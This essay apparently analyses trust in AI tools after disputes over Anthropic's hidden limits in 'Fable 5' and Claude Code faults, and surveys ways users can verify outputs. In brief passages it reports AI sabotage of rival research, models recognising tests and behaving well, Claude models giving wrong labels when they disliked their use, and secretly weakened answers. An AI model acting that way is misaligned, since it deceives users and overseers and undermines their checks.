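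How far that worry spreads depends on how much people trust the company, and they trusted it less after the spring. Goldman mentioned the earlier complaints about Claude Code in her report on Fable 5. People who had just spent weeks hearing that nothing much was wrong were not inclined to believe that hidden limits would stay within 0.03%.

A customer can learn from a system card that she should use another tool for a whole field, but not which of last week's answers she should redo. If 30 of her 100 answers were weakened, she has to recheck all 100 or throw them all away. With a notice on each weakened answer, she would recheck only those 30. The disclosure of the policy fell short because it gave people reason for suspicion without the information to act on it.

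Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it sells models to companies that build their own, and the limits applied to work that could help them compete. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asks why AI research alone did not get a classifier and a notice, as biology did. He argues that if Anthropic cared so much about the risk, it would not have released the model with such an unclear safeguard. To him, this looks like a way to entrench Anthropic's market position. He accepts the company's right to restrict biology and cybersecurity because it did so openly, though he finds those filters oversensitive.

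The facts are consistent with either motive. A company could choose to weaken rivals' work because it was worried about safety or because it was worried about competitors, and thezvi suspects a little of each. Anthropic's explanation, that hidden limits allowed a narrower target, is also consistent with both. Critics could therefore doubt the company's motives without catching it in a lie.

Weakening a model in a controlled way may also be harder than it sounds. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase distress by the company's measures. But customers still have some reason to ask how engineers know they can make a model worse at one subject without affecting anything else.

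### What developers ask of their own models

Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, lets Claude refuse all or part of a task without always giving a reason, but Claude should be open about declining. The constitution calls it a form of dishonesty to deliver a "watered-down" result while pretending otherwise. Businesses that build products on Claude may narrow what it helps with, but Claude should still tell their users what it cannot do for them so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also asks them to be open when they do not fully comply with a request, though they may sometimes withhold the reason.

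Both documents allow some secrecy about why a model holds back, but almost none about whether it does. Anthropic did the reverse with the original limits in Fable 5. It published the reason for them but hid the individual cases in which the model held back.

Strictly, these rules cover what the model does, and the company decided on the limits. If Anthropic changes a model's internal calculations, the model may still give the best answer it can and make no false claim about its effort. Under the earlier distinction between ability and integrity, the lapse in integrity could therefore be the company's rather than the model's. This makes little difference to a researcher who asked Fable 5 for help with a slow training program and got something worse under the same name.

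thezvi also noticed a similar tension in the system card. Anthropic tests whether Claude might, of its own accord, undermine research at other large AI developers, because the company thinks this could lead to disaster. A researcher at one of those developers could not have told from the output whether a weak answer came from sabotage by the model or from Anthropic's hidden limits. Hiding the limits would therefore have made real sabotage harder to detect. When the limits are visible, unexplained bad work is still a warning sign.

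### Whether users left

After both episodes some people said they were leaving, but no public figures show how many did. Nolan reports cancellations without a count, and Anthropic does not publish its number of subscribers. On the day of the Claude Code postmortem, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and said that Codex, its rival coding agent, had 4 million active users, some of whom may have come from Claude. About half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used models from both companies. A dissatisfied user could therefore move difficult tasks to Codex and keep paying for Claude, which a count of cancellations would not show.

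Anthropic's revenue kept growing. In April its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $30 billion, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025. In August Reuters reported, citing a single source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July, more than double the April figure. That period included the end of the trouble with Claude Code and the whole dispute over Fable 5.

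If the source was right, this rules out a mass departure of paying customers, but it is little evidence against smaller losses. If customers worth a tenth of April's revenue had left for good, Anthropic would have needed $38 billion in new business instead of $35 billion to reach the same total. Demand for coding agents was growing so quickly that new customers could easily have made up the difference. The Claude app was also gaining users much faster in March, while the lower effort setting was in effect. These new users had no reason to miss the earlier default because they had never used it.

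Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust. Anthropic had moved large business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst estimated could triple the cost for the heaviest users. Many businesses reach Claude through the API, which the spring's faults did not affect. Large contracts take time to end. Someone who has stopped trusting Claude's work may also keep buying it and check everything, as many developers evidently do.

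The aftermath of the Fable 5 dispute is even harder to interpret. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, after the US government issued an export-control directive. That was three days after the release and one day after the revised system card. Anyone who stopped using Fable 5 that week may have done so because of the suspension.

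Individual reactions provide a little more evidence, though people who write in public are not typical customers. In a June 11 note, Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but wrote that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". thezvi considered the matter mostly solved and praised the speed of the reversal. By his account, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible notices but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction. AMD's engineers had objected loudly in the spring, but AMD's undated article *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* describes a friendly conversation with Cherny about coding agents. The article shows good relations between the two companies, but it may not indicate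 which tool Laurenzo's team uses.

### Which predictions held

The view that trust outlasts failures fits the revenue best, subject to the reservations above. It also fits the way people divided over Fable 5. Lambert, who had long argued for open models, saw the episode as further proof that a closed company would abuse its position. thezvi, who thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict rivals, saw it as a bad mistake that the company had corrected. Both mostly kept the opinions they already held, like the British respondents who read the same news about modified food in opposite ways.

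The asymmetry principle fits the speed of the loss less well than it fits the recovery. Complaints about Claude Code built up over weeks, and in the betting experiment, too, several confidently wrong answers did more harm than one. The recovery fits better because working software and a fresh quota did not immediately satisfy people who had been angry for a month. Nobody measured their trust before and after, so the size of the loss is unknown.

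Only the third view explains why most of Fable 5's critics objected without any sign that they had received a weakened answer. Such answers could have reached only a small fraction of its users in the first two days, and the critics objected to what the policy showed about the company. In the spring, too, much of the bitterness was about the company's replies, even though the faults were accidents. If only the damage had mattered, seven weeks of bad sessions should have caused a far greater outcry than two days of hidden limits.

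This view predicts that Anthropic would lose trust by deliberately making Claude worse, and that a fix would not restore it. Lambert's note supports this prediction, but it remains in doubt because Ball and thezvi forgave the company within days, perhaps because Anthropic had disclosed the limits itself. Users might react differently if they discovered a secret limit themselves, but neither episode tested that.

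## Rebuilding trust, or replacing it with checks

Some of Anthropic's critics forgave the company soon after it apologised for the hidden limits in Fable 5, so a maker can apparently repair some lost trust by what it says. Users can also try to rely less on trust by setting up checks that would expose a fault regardless of what the maker says.

### Apologies and denials

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior job as a tax accountant. In the film, the recruiter said that people at the applicant's last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either took the blame, apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and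 blamed office politics.

An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when a woman was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating. Students thought she was more honest when she denied cheating than when she apologized for it, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. The pattern did not appear in their ratings of her competence.

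An apology confirms the fault but also promises improvement. By Reeder and Brewer's reasoning, admitting ignorance does a person little harm, while admitting to cheating does a lot, and a dishonest person can promise improvement too. This goes against the usual advice to companies. Fuoli et al. note that research on corporate crises has generally regarded an apology as the best way to restore a company's image.

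All the students heard about the same faulty tax return, and only the reason they were given for it differed. Apologising for a bug therefore helps an AI company only if customers believe it was a bug, and the company has a reason to describe a deliberate decision as a mistake.

Neither reply seems to have restored trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the unproven accusation alone lowered trust significantly. Trust was higher after the applicant replied, but generally still lower than before the accusation. A false rumour that a company has secretly weakened its model could do similar damage, and the company cannot avoid it by keeping quiet. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that replies that neither confirm nor deny an accusation work poorly for both kinds of failure. Such replies leave the suspicion of guilt in place and promise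 no improvement.

### A denial that turns out to be false

In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, 444 students saw the interview and then read the state accountancy board's ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the board found her guilty, students trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied the accusation. The reverse was true when it found her innocent.

However, the penalty for lying was smallest when the board found her guilty of cheating on purpose. Students who had heard her deny it rated her hardly any worse on most measures than students who had heard her confess. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and suggested that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. Judging by these results alone, a company that has cheated its customers should deny it, since it might not be found out, and if it is, it loses little more than it would have by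 confessing.

But those students judged a stranger once, while a customer of an AI company depends on its statements every week, for example about which model is answering her. One false denial makes all of those statements less useful to her. A false denial is also more likely to be discovered when thousands of customers keep logs and many employees know the truth. Suppose a company would lose 10% of its customers by confessing and 30% if they caught it in a false denial. Denial would then lose fewer customers on average only if the chance of discovery were below one in three.

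A long relationship doesn't guarantee that honesty will help, though. Kim and colleagues cite a cooperation experiment in which admitting fault worked better than denial after short interactions, but denial could work better after longer ones. Anthropic never had the choice between admitting and denying fault over Fable 5, because its own system card had described the limits.

### Explaining why a tool errs

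Users may also want to know why the tool failed. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, cite a similar finding that people more readily accepted a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason.

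Explanations can therefore restore trust without improving calibration. The useful ones tell users where to expect errors, which a general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't do. Suppose a tenth of the pump engineer's jobs include start-ups, and the agent wrongly filters the data in 20% of those jobs and 0.1% of the others. About 2% of all her jobs are wrong. If the maker tells her that the agent mistakes start-up shocks for sensor faults, she can check just that tenth of her jobs and find about 96% of the errors. If the maker gives her a wrong explanation and she checks an unrelated tenth, she will find about 10% of them and may feel just as safe.

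### Apologies written by chatbots

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people recruited online which kind of chatbot apology they preferred. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of a stereotype, or invented a citation. They then chose between two of three kinds of apology. A bare apology was only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm to the user. The same correction followed each apology.

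Participants preferred the explanation after the wrong booking time and empathy after the stereotype, but had no clear preference after the invented citation. They also said an invented citation would make them less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer than a wrong booking time would. Technical users may have good reason to react the same way, since a traveller can probably spot a wrong booking time from memory, but an invented citation looks real until somebody searches for it.

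Explanations can also backfire. In about 12% of their comments, people who rejected an explanatory apology called it an excuse or an attempt to shift blame, and in about 7% they said it made the chatbot less credible. In the citation case, the chatbot explained that it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is a good reason to trust its next citation less.

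Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, not whether trust returned. Their chatbot also corrected every error, which real chatbots do not always do. One participant thought a single correction should teach the AI not to repeat a mistake. But unlike the accountant, who could keep her promise to do better, a language model does not normally learn from a conversation once it is over. It can give an apology that sounds sincere enough to please the user and make the same error the next day.

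### Correcting errors in front of the user

A maker might instead try to earn trust by showing users that a check catches the errors. A different Kim and colleagues, whose term "epistemic dependence" appeared earlier, tested this in 2026 with 157 people who played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some groups the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, then caught it by consulting a rule book, asking an AI assistant to check, or receiving an automatic warning from the assistant. All participants ended up with a correct schedule.

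The table shows how likely participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who checked the choices | Adviser made no error | Adviser overlooked an error |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Errors significantly reduced trust in the adviser even though they were always corrected. Without AI, average trust was 85 points out of 100 when the adviser made no error and 64 when the adviser did. The AI assistant gained no significant trust by catching errors. Trust in the adviser fell least with automatic checks, but each group had only 22 to 29 people, and the differences between the three kinds of checking could be due to chance. Participants met the assistant just once and never saw it make a mistake, so they had little basis for judging it.

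If users treat AI tools the same way, adding visible checks may reduce their trust in a company's main tool without earning any for the checker. That would give the company a reason to hide corrections. But the pump engineer would be better off trusting the tool less if she had been unaware of its errors.

### Tests with known answers

Programmers already accept a lot of work without fully trusting the person who did it. Weisz and colleagues interviewed 11 software engineers about an AI tool that translated code from Java into Python. In its developers' own tests, the tool's first choice was right only 35% of the time. The engineers worried about errors, but less so because translated code would go through the usual tests and reviews before anyone used it. One said that at least one other person reviews all the code his team puts into production, and that he would need the same level of trust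 in an AI system.

None of the 11 participants had used a code-generating tool before, so they were predicting what they would do. Several found a real error in the translation they saw, but that code was short. Human and automated reviews both missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026.

For work like the pump engineer's, reviewing the code may not be enough, because a badly chosen filter can look sensible. She could use known-answer tests, where she already has the right answers. She could give the agent old recordings from a pump whose bracket cracked after a known time, or add artificial start-up shocks to clean data and see whether the agent keeps them.

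Suppose she runs 40 such tests every month, the agent usually passes 95% of them, and she investigates whenever it fails at least six. If nothing has changed, she will get a false alarm about once every 70 months. If an update lowers the pass rate to 75%, she has a 96% chance of noticing that month. If it lowers the rate only to 90%, the chance is about 21%, although the agent now fails twice as often.

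The tests also miss any fault they do not cover. If all 40 recordings come from pumps that never stop, the agent can pass every time and still discard start-up shocks. Tests become less reliable once they are published, because a model may have seen the answers in training. A model that was holding back might also recognise a test and behave well, so the engineer should make her tests look like ordinary work.

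### How many outputs to check

Checking a random sample of real outputs avoids having to invent tests. If 1% of the tool's outputs were faulty, the chance of checking 300 and finding nothing wrong would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

After 300 checks without a fault, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 checks without a fault, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. She can estimate the number of checks by dividing 3 by the fault rate she wants to rule out.

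If a reviewer finds one fault in her sample, she needs about 470 checks instead of 300 to be equally confident that the fault rate is below 1%. If her checks detect only 80% of faults, she needs about 375 checks that find no faults, assuming she misses faults at random. If her checks always miss one kind of fault, doing more of them will not reveal it.

The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the work she cares about. Suppose the tool makes errors only on one topic, which accounts for 0.5% of her jobs, and gets 30% of those jobs wrong. The overall fault rate is 0.15%, so a random sample of 300 has a 64% chance of containing no fault. She could correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of all her outputs are faulty, but that figure would greatly understate the 30% fault rate on this topic.

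If she never checks a topic, perhaps because she checks only routine jobs, she could check three million outputs and still learn nothing about how the tool handles it. To be as sure about that topic as she is about her work in general, she would need about 300 checks on it alone, and 20 topics would require 6,000. Fable 5's original limits and DeepSeek's weaker code for Tibetan customers both affected only certain topics. A user who does not know which topics are affected has to guess which ones to test.

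### Knowing which model did the work

Past checks are also a poor guide if the maker has since changed the tool. Some providers let customers choose a fixed version of a model, so that an update doesn't replace it without their knowledge. The engineer can then test that version once and rely on the result for longer. She can also repeat an old analysis with the same model, though the answer may differ because the text is generated partly at random.

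Pinning a model version keeps its existing faults and does not stop the software around it from changing. All three faults in Claude Code were in that software, so she would also have to keep the same program version and settings. The provider will eventually retire the old model version, and she will have to run her tests again.

A notice when a fallback occurs solves a narrower problem by showing the user which results to recheck. It should come from the provider's software rather than the model, since an agent built on Kimi once identified itself as Claude Opus for seven hours. The output file should also include the notice, for colleagues who receive only the file. But no notice will appear for a change that the provider hides or has not discovered.

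### Second opinions and independent benchmarks

Running the same task on a second model, preferably from another company, can expose faults in either model or either provider's software. Suppose each model is wrong in 2% of jobs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.04% of jobs. If they share 30% of their errors, both will be wrong in 0.6% of jobs, and the second model will expose only 70% of the first one's errors.

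Two models can easily make the same errors, because they learn from many of the same texts and receive the same unclear requests. If most textbooks recommend treating extreme readings as sensor faults, both may discard readings of real shocks at start-up.

Someone also has to resolve disagreements between the models. In the example with shared errors, the models would disagree in about 2.8% of jobs, and the first model would be right in half of those. Many technical questions also have more than one reasonable answer, so an estimate of 24 years from the second model would not show that the first model's estimate of 22 was wrong. Asking the second model to grade the first model's answer takes less effort than comparing two complete analyses, but the result then depends on the grader's judgement, and Claude models gave wrong labels when they disliked how their employer would use the labels.

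Independent benchmarks let an outside group do some of this checking for everybody. They can expose exaggerated claims and show large differences between fields, as Laban and colleagues' editing test did. But they cover particular versions and tasks, perhaps with different settings from a user's own. A high average can hide a serious weakness in the user's specialty, and a good score is weak evidence that no fault will appear later.

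### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a whole proof. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated axioms and results it has already checked.

Formal proof checking comes closest of these methods to making trust in the author unnecessary. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects any invalid step, however persuasive or dishonest the AI model that wrote it, and a valid proof is equally good whether it comes from an untrustworthy model or a famous mathematician.

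OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) accompanied the release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. At one week per manuscript, an expert would need about 14 years to check them all by hand. The Lean proofs remove most of that work for the results they cover. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

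Lean checks the theorem as written in the formal language, which may not be the theorem its writer meant. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction of natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a familiar-looking formula that means something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a theorem assumes that a load is both above 10 kilonewtons and below 5, Lean will accept a proof that the bracket lasts forever, since no load meets both conditions.

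A reader therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript. She should also look for extra axioms and steps that the author marked as unproved, which Lean allows but reports. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

Proofs about engineering software also can't show that the program's assumptions about the equipment are true. The pump engineer could in principle get a proof that her program discards only readings more than four times the average. But no proof about the program could show that those readings were sensor faults, because that depends on what happened at the pump.

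### When checking costs more than the tool saves

The obvious objection to checks is that nobody will use a tool if checking it takes longer than doing the work. Suppose an analysis takes an engineer four hours by hand and one hour with the agent. If she redoes every analysis by hand to check it, each one takes five hours instead of four.

Random sampling takes a lot of time for one person too. If she can check a job only by redoing it, 300 checks take 1,200 hours, more than half a working year. She would need to use the tool on 400 other jobs to recover that time, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. The 3,000 checks needed to show a fault rate below 0.1% would take six or seven years.

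The rule that compares the time a check takes with the loss it prevents still allows many quicker checks, such as a one-minute look at the plot. Sharing the checks helps even more. If 50 engineers in a company do similar work with the same version of the tool, they can divide the 300 checks among themselves and spend 24 hours each. A set of 40 known-answer tests might take 80 hours to build and two hours a month to run, or 104 hours in the first year. A single user would have to save three hours on each of 35 jobs to make up for that, while in a team of ten each person's share is about ten hours.

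Some important work will still have no practical check. People also make silent errors, so doing this work by hand is not necessarily safer. If an engineer would get 5% of these analyses wrong by hand and the tool gets 2% wrong, refusing to use the tool would make her results worse. If an error could injure somebody, she may need to do the analysis both by hand and with the tool, even though the tool then saves her no time.
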